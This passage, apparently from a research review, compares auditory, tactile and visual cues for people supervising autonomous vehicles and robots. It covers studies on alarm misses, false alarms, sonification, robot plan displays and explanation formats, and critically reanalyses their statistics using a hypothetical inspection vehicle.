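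These gains are large, but the conditions favored the cues. No cue was wrong, and every target had one. The cadets also had no other work for a cue to interrupt, since every cue pointed to something they were supposed to find. An alert from Vehicle 2, by contrast, pulls the operator away from the video.

The US Army cited this experiment when it planned cues for crews who command robotic vehicles. In *Integrating Auditory Warnings with Tactile Cues in Multimodal Displays for Challenging Environments*, Ellen Haas of the Army Research Laboratory had already discussed using such cues to warn soldiers of hazards and help them keep track of where things are. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes the later project, in which a crew in one vehicle commands two uncrewed ones. The laboratory simulated this with 14 mock-up crew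 stations, each with three touchscreens.

Part of the problem was that soldiers report an enemy's direction and distance from their own vehicle, so listeners in other vehicles have to convert the report to their own position or look at a map. The planned system would use sound and vibration to give each crew member the enemy's direction from their own position. Another part of the project would turn laser scanner data into vibrations, so that crews could keep track of their surroundings without relying only on their eyes.

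The Army aimed to improve crews' understanding of the vehicles' actions, intentions, goals and reasoning by at least 25%. The 2020 note describes the design and the target but reports no results. Even effective cues might not have met the target, because a vibration on the left side can make someone look left but can't convey why a vehicle chose its route.

### Six kinds of alarm during a take-off

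*Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* (Cun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) more recently compared alarms that used flashing text, a spoken warning, a vibration on the wrist or a combination of these. At Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, 22 people worked through a simulated aircraft take-off, following a fixed list of steps such as announcing "gear up" at a certain height. Once in each run, a scripted alarm reported a problem such as engine failure. It lasted for the full eight seconds they had to press the right key.

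Each of the 22 people received every type of alarm once at each of four moments. The table shows how many people did not press any key.

| Alarm | No step under way | Just after an easy step | Just after a harder step | During a spoken callout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Visual and sound | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual and touch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound and touch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
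| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the four moments, people missed 18 of 88 visual alarms (20%) and 2 of 88 spoken ones (2%). But 16 of the visual misses came at a single moment, just after an easy step. Cun and colleagues suggest that people relaxed after finishing it. That can't be the whole explanation, because people with no step under way had just as little to do and missed only two. Where people were looking may have mattered more, but the experimenters did not measure it.

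Cun and colleagues conclude that the three-channel alarm worked best overall. It produced the fastest responses just after the easy step. But people missed as many of these alarms as they did with sound and touch together, and only two fewer out of 88 than with sound alone. Three people also pressed the wrong key in response to the three-channel alarm when no step was under way. The results are a good reason not to rely on a visual alarm alone, but they give only weak support for using every available channel.

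The experimenters told participants to deal with the alarm before answering the spoken callout. Twenty of 22 did so when the alarm was spoken, compared with 14 when it was visual and 13 when it combined speech and vibration. The six alarms did not differ significantly when compared together, so the gap between 20 and 14 is only suggestive. Still, it is some evidence against the worry that people would miss a spoken alarm amid other speech.

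### How sound fails

Operators outside the laboratory may not match the very good record of two misses in 88. One reason is inattentional deafness, in which people fail to notice an audible sound because they are paying attention to something else. In a test that Frédéric Dehais and colleagues reported in 2014, 28 general aviation pilots each made two landings in a flight simulator, and an auditory alert sounded during both. Every pilot noticed the alert on the ordinary landing. On the other landing, which involved windshear (a sudden change in the wind), 11 pilots (39%) did not report the alert or react to it properly.

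Only three of those 11 had flown the ordinary landing first. For the other eight, the alert first sounded during the emergency, so hearing it beforehand in calmer conditions seems to have helped. A plant could easily play its alerts to operators in training. The result also shows a limit of treating sight and hearing as separate resources, since the pilots had no attention to spare for the alert even though their hearing was free.

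Frequent false alarms cause a different failure, and they are hard to avoid when real problems are rare, even with a good detector. Suppose Vehicle 2 checks its position 1,000 times in a shift and is lost on ten of them. If its software catches 95% of the real problems and wrongly raises an alert on 5% of the other checks, the operator will hear about 9.5 true alerts and 49.5 false ones, so about five in six alerts will be false.

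Hospitals have recorded similar proportions of false alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) logged the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. After enough false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

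In laboratory tests that James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995, about nine in ten people responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, so the slower response isn't simply carelessness. If the plant operator treated Vehicle 2's alerts the same way, they would ignore most of the real ones along with the false ones.

In 2006, Dixon and Wickens ran experiments with 32 and 24 people who flew a simulated drone with an unreliable alert. People handled system failures worse when the alert tended to give false alarms. They did worse on their other tasks when it tended to miss real failures, presumably because they went back to checking the gauges themselves. Making Vehicle 2's alerts less sensitive may therefore annoy the operator less but leave them with less attention for the video.

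One remedy is to tell the operator how likely the problem is. Ho and colleagues and Sarter both point to the likelihood alarm, which Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz described in 1988. This alarm indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, rather than just switching on or off. The operator can then finish with the video before looking into a possible failure, but respond immediately if the failure is certain.

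In the tracking experiment with 62 people described earlier, tones produced lower workload than icons only when there was no background noise. The experiments most favourable to sound took place in rooms far quieter than many pump houses. Hancock and colleagues worked in a laboratory without competing noise, and Cun and colleagues played their spoken alarms at 40 to 60 decibels over a background of 30 to 40.

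One alarm can also mask another that would be easy to hear alone, if it is loud enough and the two have similar frequencies. If all three inspection vehicles use the same tone, the operator may hear Vehicle 1 and not realize that Vehicle 2 is sounding too. Giving the vehicles tones at different frequencies reduces this masking, but making every alarm louder does not, because the masking alarm gets louder too.

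### When touch does better

Some of the best evidence for touch comes from cockpits, where the automation sometimes changes its own mode without the pilots noticing. Sarter describes two experiments from her laboratory, published in 1999 and 2000, in which instructor pilots flew a simulated airliner. A baseline group had only the small mode display found in modern cockpits. Other groups had a more conspicuous version of that display, a strip of light along the bottom of the screens, or vibrations on the wrist.

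All of the new cues helped pilots notice changes that the simulated automation had made on its own. When the pilots were busiest, those with vibrations noticed nearly every change, while those with the new visual cues still missed a considerable number. None of the cues measurably affected how well the pilots flew or whether they noticed other aircraft.

A vibration on the inner or outer wrist indicated which of two changes had occurred, and pilots misread seven of 168 (4%). The visual cues indicated the change by colour, and pilots misread one of 576. Touch was better for noticing a change but slightly worse for identifying it, which agrees with the finding by Lu and colleagues that people are more accurate with touch when the signal is simple.

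The vibrations also have to be short. Ho's students became less accurate when they counted a long series of pulses on their wrists while controlling traffic, whereas Sarter's pilots felt a brief cue and kept flying. Ho and colleagues use this difference to explain why touch interfered with a visual task in one experiment but not the other. A short buzz could signal to the plant operator that Vehicle 2 is waiting, but a coded message in vibrations would take attention away from the video.

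Placement matters less. The cues from the cadets' belts still worked even though the left and right motors sat 90 degrees from the body's midline and the side screens were only 22.5 degrees off centre. *The Spatial Resolution of Crossmodal Attention* (Gray, Mohebbi and Tan, 2009) likewise concludes that designers need not place touch and sound warnings as precisely as visual ones.

Combining touch with sight can make feedback less effective when people are overloaded. In one laboratory task that resembled driving, people under heavy mental load kept following directions given by vibration alone. They made less use of directions given by vibration and sight together, and these combined directions disrupted their visual task. This result differs from the average benefit found by Burke and colleagues, and it suggests testing a combined alert at the busiest point of a shift rather than in a quiet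 demonstration.

For Vehicle 2, a brief buzz on the wrist is most attractive where the pump house is loud, the radio is busy or the control room is already full of tones. Only an operator wearing the wristband can feel it, and someone in a rough-riding vehicle may not notice a weak pulse.

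## Which channel best shows the agent's current state and next steps?

A buzz on the wrist can draw the plant operator's attention to Vehicle 2. The operator then needs to know the vehicle's current state and what will happen next, which are levels 1 and 3 of the SAT model. Timing a key press can be enough for an experiment on alerts, but an experiment on state and next steps also has to check what people took the message to mean.

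### Status through one channel

*Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) reports four University of Manitoba experiments in a tractor cab inside a laboratory. Participants supervised simulated self-driving farm machines on a lower screen while looking up answers to farming questions on an upper one. The machines' warnings were scripted.

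Two of the experiments used one channel at a time. Each warning identified a part of a crop sprayer (nozzle, boom or tank) and its condition. The visual warning was the letter N, B or T, in green for normal or red for abnormal. The sound and vibration warnings gave the same letter in Morse code, and their frequency indicated the condition. Participants picked the matching part and condition from a list of six combinations.

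Twenty-five people took this test. Another 25 took a harder one with three levels of urgency, shown by yellow, orange and red letters or by three frequencies. They chose from nine statements that each described a problem and what to do about it, such as stopping at once to refill an empty tank.

| Measure | Visual | Sound | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, condition test | 96.7% | 86.7% | 76.0% |
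| Preferred channel, condition test | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Correct answers, urgency test | 89.3% | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Average response time, urgency test | 7.0 s | 10.8 s | 10.6 s |
| Preferred channel, urgency test | 84% | 4% | 12% |

Ezeagba gives no response times for the condition test. She concludes that designers should put visual feedback first for both status and urgency.

The visual warnings clearly outperformed the auditory ones, but the experiments compared coloured letters with Morse code, so the format changed along with the channel. Anyone who can read recognizes a red T immediately. In Morse code, T is a dash, N is a dash and a dot, and B is a dash and three dots, so a listener who hears a dash has to wait to find out whether anything follows. The listener then has to judge the pitch with no other tone to compare it with. A voice saying "tank empty" would also be auditory and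 would need none of this decoding, but Ezeagba did not test speech.

The Morse signals did convey some information. Even vibration did much better than guessing, which would have produced about 17% correct answers in the condition test and 11% in the urgency test. But an operator who misreads half of the warnings can't rely on them. The significance tests also treat every answer as independent, although each person gave six or nine per channel. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

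Ezeagba describes the urgency test as a measure of projection, or anticipating what comes next, but the test measured this only loosely. Someone who saw an orange T had to find the medium-urgency statement about the tank. That statement gave the consequence, so they did not have to work out when the tank would run dry. The test therefore provides little evidence about how to present a prediction such as "Arrival at 14:20, one chance in five of turning back".

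The coloured letters worked much like status lights, which are among the simplest ways to show a current state. A light stays on, so the operator can check it at any moment. But it can carry only a few meanings, and people miss it when they are looking elsewhere, as Ezeagba's participants pointed out. People with the most common kind of colour blindness confuse red and green, so real status lights should also differ in position or shape. An amber light could show that Vehicle 2 is waiting for approval, but the operator would need words or a map to learn where it plans to go.

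### Why sound won one farm experiment and vibration another

Ezeagba's other two experiments paired a visual warning with either sound or vibration. According to the thesis abstract, people responded faster with vibration in one experiment and with sound in the other. The experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Sprayer experiment | Three-machine experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25, of whom 14 had farming experience | 25 without farming experience and 5 farmers |
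| Background | Quiet (44 decibels) and tractor noise (78) | Tractor noise throughout (78) |
| Vibration | On the wrist, about 180 Hz | At the waist, 28 to 64 Hz |
| Task | Press a button for any alert | Tap the alert, then identify the condition and its urgency |
| Average response with sound | 2.50 s in quiet, 2.49 s in noise | 5.30 s for non-farmers, 5.05 s for farmers |
| Average response with vibration | 2.46 s in quiet, 2.45 s in noise | 6.02 s for non-farmers, 5.49 s for farmers |
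| Preference | 76% chose vibration | 60% of non-farmers chose sound, 3 of 5 farmers chose vibration |

In the sprayer experiment, average response times were only 34 milliseconds shorter with vibration in quiet and 36 in noise, a difference of between 1% and 2%. Ezeagba reports that the difference was significant in quiet but not in noise, which is hard to reconcile with two nearly identical gaps. She attributes this to tractor noise burdening people's hearing, but that would predict a larger advantage for vibration in noise. Eye-tracking data from 16 of the participants showed no significant difference in how soon they looked at the warning.

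Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) also published this experiment as a journal article, *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*. The article covers the same 25 people, so it is not independent evidence for vibration.

The three-machine experiment gives stronger evidence that sound speeds up responses. Non-farmers responded 0.72 seconds sooner with sound, a gap about 20 times as large as in the sprayer experiment, and their eyes moved to the warning 0.28 seconds sooner. The five farmers were also faster with sound on average, but the difference was not significant, and with so few farmers the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

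The change in vibration may explain much of the reversal. Ezeagba chose the wrist frequency because research had found it close to the best for feeling vibrations, whereas the waist strap used much lower frequencies. The new participants, constant noise and harder task could also have contributed, and the design doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The results therefore don't show that vibration is better in quiet rooms and sound is better in noisy cabs.

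Once people had noticed a warning in the three-machine experiment, the added channel made little difference to what they understood.

| Measure | Non-farmers, sound | Non-farmers, vibration | Farmers, sound | Farmers, vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition correct | 89.3% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Time to identify condition | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.7 s | 5.8 s |
| Urgency correct | 94.2% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
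| Time to identify urgency | 5.7 s | 6.2 s | 6.4 s | 6.6 s |

None of these differences between sound and vibration was significant. The largest gap in accuracy, on urgency among farmers, comes from three answers out of 45. A simple explanation is that both versions also displayed a written message, so participants could read the text and ignore the Morse code in the sound or vibration.

This fits the pooled experiments on alerts, which favoured a non-visual channel for people whose eyes are busy. It also suggests that one channel can attract attention while another explains the agent's state. For Vehicle 2, a tone or buzz could prompt the operator to look at the screen, where "Waiting for approval: north track" could tell them why.

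Preferences are a poor guide to which combination works better. Three quarters of the people in the sprayer experiment preferred one combination, although it made them only about a thirtieth of a second faster. In the three-machine experiment, non-farmers gave the two combinations nearly identical usability scores (88.9 out of 100 with sound and 88.5 with vibration), although they responded faster with sound. Ezeagba reports a perfect correlation between accuracy and usability, but she prints the same set of correlations for the 25 non-farmers and the five farmers, which suggests an error in the analysis.

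### Listening for a gradual change

A warning signals a specific event, such as a tank running low. Other states change gradually, and an operator may want to know about the change before it becomes a problem. Sonification can convey these changes through sound as they happen. Anaesthetists already use a version of this, a pulse monitor whose pitch falls with the patient's oxygen level.

*Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Donmez, Cummings and Graham, 2009) compared sonification with beeps. About 40 military personnel supervised one or more simulated drones on a mainly visual display. With the beeps, they heard a single sound when a drone strayed a set distance off course or fell behind schedule. With sonification, a continuous, oscillating sound tracked how far the drone was off course. People monitored the drones better with sonification,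 whether they had one drone or several.

Suppose Vehicle 2 drifts from its route by one metre per second and beeps when it is ten metres off. The operator hears nothing for ten seconds. With a continuous sound, they might notice the drift at three metres and have seven seconds to look at the map before the vehicle would have beeped. If the sound then faded, they would know the vehicle was correcting itself and could keep watching the video. The sound conveys the current state, and its trend lets the operator anticipate the next one, so it supports both level 1 and level 3 without words.

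Donmez and colleagues warn, however, that a continuous sound may mask other audible alerts and interfere with other monitoring tasks that require divided attention. An operator can miss a brief beep for a late arrival while an oscillating sound is playing, and then has to find the delay on the screen.

Three inspection vehicles with three continuous sounds would make this worse. The plant could instead play a sound only for the vehicle furthest off its route, but it would need to test this with all three vehicles moving.

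Sound can also help people find something on a screen without describing it. In *Brief non-spatial signals facilitate visual search and temporal sensitivity in robot supervision*, Celebi, Kaduk and colleagues found that short signals carrying no information about location made visual search easier. A click as Vehicle 2's marker changes colour might help the operator pick it out from the other two, while the map would still show everything else.

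### Showing where a robot will go

People who drive a robot through its camera are already watching its surroundings and have to act continuously, so their needs differ from those of people who supervise a robot while doing other work. In *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, Mbanisi and Gennert (2022) tested visual and touch guidance for such drivers. A telepresence robot lets someone move around and talk to people in a distant place. Fifteen students drove a simulated one through a virtual hall full of moving pedestrians.

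The robot's software repeatedly calculated a safe velocity that would avoid obstacles and keep out of people's personal space. In the touch version, a motorized joystick pushed the driver's hand towards that velocity. The force was proportional to the difference between the safe velocity and the one the driver had chosen:

force = fixed gain × (safe velocity − driver's velocity)

If the driver was steering straight and the software called for a left turn, the joystick pushed left. The push faded as the driver complied. This feedback conveyed the correction needed at that instant, but not where the robot would be a few seconds later.

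One visual version drew the suggested path ahead of the robot in the camera view. Another essentially pictured the force, using bars on the left or right whose length showed how much to steer. After using each type of guidance, drivers rated how well they understood the software's intentions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely well).

| Guidance | Rated understanding of intent | Average time per drive |
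|---|---|---|
| None | Not rated | 41.6 s |
| Touch only | 3.73 | 59.8 s |
| Drawn path only | 5.80 | 44.2 s |
| Steering bars only | 5.40 | 53.9 s |
| Touch and drawn path | 5.33 | 49.7 s |
| Touch and steering bars | 5.47 | 50.8 s |

Adding touch to either visual guide did not significantly raise rated understanding, and with the drawn path the average was slightly lower. Some drivers said they could not tell what the joystick was trying to do, and Mbanisi and Gennert suggest that the rapidly changing forces distracted them.

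The visual guides' advantage over touch is less certain than the average ratings suggest. Ratings differed significantly across the five types of guidance, but no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the drawn path and touch alone came closest to significance. Drivers also rated only how well they felt they understood the software, and nobody asked them to predict what it would do.

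No form of guidance significantly changed driving time, distance travelled or intrusions into personal space. Unassisted drivers had the shortest average time, although times varied widely. The task may have been too easy for guidance to help, since drivers were fairly confident that they could manage alone (5.07 out of 7). The sample of 15 people may also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

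Even so, six drivers ranked touch with the drawn path as their favourite, twice as many as chose any other option, while 11 ranked touch alone last. Some described the push as a reminder or as help when they were confused. Drivers may therefore like a push even if it doesn't improve their understanding of the plan. Adding touch to the drawn path also reduced their sense of control, from an average of 6.33 to 5.47.

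### Taking turns with a robot and moving together

Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, tested similar cues in two tasks with a real robot arm. Seventy-nine engineering students aged 22 to 28, none with professional experience with such robots, worked beside the arm.

In the turn-taking task, a student and the arm alternately added blocks to a tower. When a camera detected that the student's hand had left the workspace, the arm made its next move. The students learned it was their turn from the arm's movement alone, from a voice, from a message on a screen in the table, or from voice and screen together.

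In the joint-control task, the student and the arm moved a ball along a path by pulling strings at the same time. The student controlled its sideways movement and the arm controlled its movement along the path. The student got directions from a voice that said "Pull right" or "Pull left", from arrows on the screen, or from both. A red circle on the tabletop screen, designed for this task, also marked the ball's next target.

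Students later rated how well they had understood the task with each cue. The table shows the share who rated their understanding above the midpoint of the scale.

| Cue | Turn-taking time | Turn-taking, felt they understood | Joint-control time | Joint control, felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 min | 65.8% | 2.05 min | 40.5% |
| Voice | 2.62 min | 68.4% | 1.85 min | 46.8% |
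| Screen | 2.87 min | 56.9% | 1.70 min | 42.7% |
| Voice and screen | 3.05 min | 77.2% | 1.57 min | 51.9% |
| Target marker | Not used | Not used | 1.23 min | 61.6% |

In turn-taking, the combined cue received the best ratings, but students took 43 seconds longer with it than with no cue. The arm's movement already showed whose turn it was, so the cue added little information, and students may have waited for it before acting. The better ratings are uncertain. On the measure combining comfort, understanding and experience, the screen alone did significantly worse than each of the other three conditions, but no other differences were significant, including that between the combined cue and no cue.

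In joint control, every cue saved time, and the target marker saved 49 seconds. The marker and the arrows differed by 0.47 minutes, about three times the 0.15-minute difference between the arrows and the voice. The marker and the arrows were both visual, so changing what the screen showed seems to have mattered more than changing the channel. An arrow or a spoken direction corrects the present error, whereas the marker lets the student see the next position and plan the movement towards it. The path in the telepresence experiment had the same advantage over a push on the joystick.

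These cues are only partly examples of agent transparency. "Pull right" is an instruction to the student, and the target marker shows where the ball should go, not what the arm is about to do. The cues are better evidence about how to guide someone through shared work than about how to report a robot's intentions.

### Could practice explain the joint-control results?

Biton and colleagues gave every student the cues in the same fixed order. They acknowledge that learning or fatigue could have affected the results, but they do not state the order. Each cue had four repetitions, so if the order matched their list of cues, students had done the joint task 16 times before they first used the target marker. Students would probably have become faster with practice even if none of the cues had helped.

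The average time fell by 0.20 minutes from no cue to voice, by another 0.15 from voice to screen, and by another 0.13 from screen to both together. Practice often produces shrinking gains like these. The target marker then cut the time by a further 0.34 minutes, a larger drop than practice alone would normally produce so late. If the cues were tested in the listed order, the marker probably helped, but the advantages of the other cues could be mostly due to practice.

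Practice cannot explain why turn-taking became slower, because any effect of practice would have hidden some of the delay the cues caused. Boredom or fatigue could have slowed the students instead, despite two-minute rests between conditions. An experiment that varied the order of conditions across students could separate the effect of the cues from that of boredom or fatigue.

The reported statistics also don't match the stated sample of 79 people. In this kind of analysis, the second degrees-of-freedom figure divided by the first should equal the number of people minus one. For turn-taking, 192.82 ÷ 2.35 is about 82, which implies 83 people. For joint control, 203.51 ÷ 2.54 is about 80, which implies 81. Rounding is too small to explain either difference. Most of the questionnaire percentages fit 79 people, so the timing data may have come from a slightly different group.

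The turn-taking figures also conflict with each other. The overall effect on time is so strong (F = 692.53) that the no-cue and voice conditions should differ by at least seven standard errors, but the reported p-value of 0.007 for that pair corresponds to a difference of only about half that size. The average times may still be right, though the significance tests need checking before anyone relies on them.

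Evidence of physical strain was limited. In joint control, a stress index based on heart rhythm was highest with the target marker, but the difference was significant only when compared with the arrows. The students also completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but the article does not give scores for each cue, so it does not show whether the fastest guide was also more mentally demanding.

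### Why the ranking changes with the task

The same students worked fastest without cues in one task and slowest without them in the other, probably because the tasks differed in how much they could already see. A person sitting across from a robot arm can see it place a block and withdraw. The turn-taking result is therefore a reason not to add a spoken "your turn" to a machine whose movements already make that clear. It doesn't justify keeping Vehicle 2 silent, because the plant operator can observe the vehicle only through its reports.

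Where people are looking also matters. The target marker and the drawn path appeared in or beside the scene people were already watching. Ezeagba's participants were searching the internet on another screen, so a warning first had to draw their eyes away. A predicted route on Vehicle 2's map would have the same problem while the operator was checking video. A tone could signal that the route had changed, and the map could then show the new route for as long as the operator needed it.

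The best display can also change during a shift. While Vehicle 2 drives itself, the operator may need only a status light and an occasional tone. If the vehicle starts to slide on soft ground, a continuous sound could let them follow the drift without looking away from the video. If they then take over steering using the vehicle's camera, the predicted path should move from the map to the camera view.

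## Should an agent explain its reasoning in pictures, text or speech?

A predicted path on the map shows the plant operator that Vehicle 2 will take the north track, but not why. The operator may need the reason, which belongs to level 2 of the SAT model, to judge the plan. For example, if the vehicle reports that the water on the east road is too deep, an operator who knows that a crew pumped the road dry an hour ago can overrule the vehicle.

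Vehicle 2 could shade the flooded stretch on the map, print a sentence or speak one. The ideal experiment would give people the same reason in each form and then test what they understood. Most available experiments fall short because the content changed along with the format or people only rated what they liked.

### A live display of a robot's plan

R5 is a small tracked robot, built at the University of Bath, that searches a space for people. Its software has six goals, called drives, such as avoiding obstacles, protecting the motors, detecting a human and sleeping to save the battery. Sensor readings activate the drives, and an urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. When R5 senses heat that might come from a person, it moves about and flashes coloured lights. An onlooker can see this behaviour but not its purpose, which is to make the person move and so help the heat sensor confirm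 that someone is there.

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether a live picture of this process would help. Their display drew the robot's plan as a tree of labelled boxes and highlighted each box as the robot acted on it. They showed only the top levels, mainly the six drives, to keep the picture simple.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of the real robot, 23 with the display and 22 without. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person for at least three minutes. The monitor beside its pen showed the plan to 27 of them and was off for the other 28. Everyone then wrote down what they thought the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know each person's group scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy.

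| Measure | Video, robot only | Video with display | Live, robot only | Live with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The maximum accuracy score in the video experiment was six. The paper also gives a maximum of six for the live experiment, but the score there included a fourth question, which would make the maximum eight.

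The display raised accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments, a large and significant gain. In the video experiment, the share of people who said they understood the robot's aim hardly changed, so asking only that question would have missed the benefit. Even with the display, many people misunderstood the robot. Some with science or engineering degrees thought it was mapping the room or looking for certain colours.

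The display also included text, and one box was labelled "Detect Human", which is nearly the answer to the question of what the robot was for. Wortham and colleagues did not test the labels without the diagram, so a single line of text naming the active drive might have worked as well. The observers also had nothing else to do, whereas the plant operator would have to look away from the inspection video to follow a diagram like this, and might miss several changes while watching the video.

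### A robot that mutters

A robot that moves from room to room can't always have a monitor beside it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) instead had a robot announce aloud the behaviours it selected. People understood the robot significantly better with the speech, and Wortham and Rogers describe the improvement as comparable to the one from the live display. The speech did not significantly change people's emotional response to the robot, though it may have made their feelings slightly more positive.

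Wortham and Rogers refer to the display as previous work, so they appear to have compared speech and pictures across experiments. Differences in audience or procedure could hide a real difference between the two. The result is good evidence that muttering is better than silence, but weaker evidence that it is as good as a display.

Speech can also fall behind the robot's actions, because a voice has to announce events one after another, while a screen can show several at once by highlighting several boxes. R5's planning software reports in real time whenever part of the plan runs, succeeds or fails. At the reading-aloud rate of 183 words a minute, a three-word phrase takes about a second. If the plan produced five events a second, a voice reporting them all would be 40 announcements behind after ten seconds.

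The designer therefore has to limit how much the robot announces. The robot could announce only a change of drive, not the smaller steps within it. It could also discard announcements that are out of date and wait for a set time before repeating a phrase. Each rule makes the speech easier to follow but leaves out some of the reasoning. Vehicle 2 might measure the water many times as it approaches the flood, but it would need to say "Water too deep" only once, when it turns.

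### The same facts as charts, text and speech

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compares formats more closely, using a task without robots. In the study, 375 people online rated the credibility of four statements on a scale from 1 to 100. The statements came from fact-checking websites, so the experimenters knew the right answers. One group had no help. The other five saw or heard advice that the experimenters had scripted to resemble the output of a credibility-checking program.

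The text version began with a verdict, such as that the system believed the claim was "somewhat credible". It then gave the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. A synthetic voice read the same text to the speech group. The chart group saw a bar for the probability, a pie chart of the articles and a bar for the sources. Two more groups got the charts, one with the text and the other with the speech.

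| Explanation | People | Ratings in the correct quarter of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 34.1% |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 57 | 55.3% |
| Speech | 58 | 55.6% |

Every explanation that included text or speech improved accuracy, while charts alone did not improve it significantly. Adding charts to text raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and adding them to speech lowered it by 0.3 points, but neither difference was significant. The combined explanations therefore seem to have improved accuracy more than charts alone because they included words, and people gained little from having two formats.

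This may be because the text stated the system's verdict, whereas people with the charts had to work it out from a bar. Robbemond and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the system more when it used speech as well as charts, but their trust questionnaire found no significant difference between the groups. An experimenter could separate the effect of the verdict from that of the format by printing "somewhat credible" above the charts and running the comparison again.

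Speech scored 8.4 points higher than text, but with about 240 ratings per group, a gap that size could arise by chance. The participants also had no other visual task, so the experiment did not test the main advantage speech should have under multiple resource theory.

The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because the advice was always correct. Anyone who copied the stated probability onto the scale would have been right every time, yet even the best group was right only 56% of the time. People followed the advice more as they went along, and accuracy across all groups rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth. If the advice had been wrong, the format that persuaded the most people would have caused the most errors.

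The experiment also had no group that received the verdict without an explanation, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the advice itself. The plant operator, for example, could trust Vehicle 2's advice that the north track is better without being able to see that its depth reading is out of date.

### Explanations that combine words and pictures

Robbemond and colleagues also describe several experiments with pictures other than probability charts. In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues compared graphical and text explanations of estimated reading times for news articles. People preferred the graphical explanations but identified the reading times more accurately with text, so a preference survey would again have led a designer to choose the less effective format.

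Pictures can also be too persuasive. Yang and colleagues found that visual explanations increased people's trust in a program that classified items, but could also lead them to accept its mistakes. A map that shows water as a crisp blue patch might have the same effect on Vehicle 2's operator, because the patch would look equally convincing whether the vehicle had measured the water a minute ago or estimated its extent from an old survey.

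Words and pictures help most when each supplies something the other lacks. In 2018, Dong Huk Park and colleagues described a program that answered questions about photographs and explained its answers by highlighting the relevant part of the photograph, giving a written reason, or both. The two kinds of explanation complemented each other, and which one explained more varied from case to case. Explanations also helped people judge whether the program's answer was right.

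Vehicle 2's detour has the same structure. Shading can show where the water is and whether it covers the whole road or only one lane. A label can add that the water is 60 centimetres deep and the vehicle's limit is 40. The label doesn't repeat the shading, and placing it on the shaded patch avoids the split-attention problem.

The charts in the credibility experiment had no such advantage because they showed numbers that had no location or shape to depict. When the charts appeared with the text, they also repeated its numbers. The tiny gain from adding them is therefore not evidence against combining a map with a caption.

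Some tasks are done best with text and speech together. In an experiment by Yujia Cao and colleagues, published in 2009, people played crisis managers after an earthquake and had to tell rescue workers where victims were, under heavy time pressure. They received the information as text, images, speech or other sounds. According to Robbemond and colleagues, combining text with speech worked best. But the players were passing on information, not judging whether a machine's reasoning was sound, so the result may not apply to an operator who is checking a plan.

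### Simulated readers and listeners

More recent work has compared voice and text mathematically. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, treat an explanation as a message that passes from a model to a person and may lose information on the way. They start from attributions, numbers that show how much each input pushed a model towards its answer. Their first measure is the share of information in these numbers that reaches the person:

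retention = information shared by the attributions and the person's understanding ÷ information in the attributions

Perfect understanding gives a retention of 1. The next step divides retention by cognitive load, the effort of taking in the message. Load depends on the explanation's duration and its complexity:

comprehension efficiency = retention ÷ (a × duration + b × complexity)

The constants a and b depend on the channel. Duration can be in words for text or seconds for speech, so a has to convert both into a common measure of effort.

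The value of a, the effort per word read or per second heard, can decide whether text or speech is more efficient. For example, a 60-word explanation of the detour might take 20 seconds to speak, and people might retain 80% of it either way. If reading takes 0.02 units of effort per word and complexity is ignored, text has a load of 1.2 and an efficiency of 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.67. If listening takes 0.08 units per second, speech has a load of 1.6 and an efficiency of 0.50, less than text. If listening takes 0.05 units per second, speech has a load of 1.0 and an efficiency of 0.80, more than text. Only measurements of real readers and listeners could show which value is right.

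Rajhans and Khawarey compared text and voice explanations using 360 simulated data points rather than measurements, with 30 points for each combination of channel, style (brief, detailed or analogy) and subject (finance or genetics). Text scored higher on comprehension efficiency. Voice had a smaller trust calibration error, the average gap between a person's trust and the probability that the model is correct. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how people respond.

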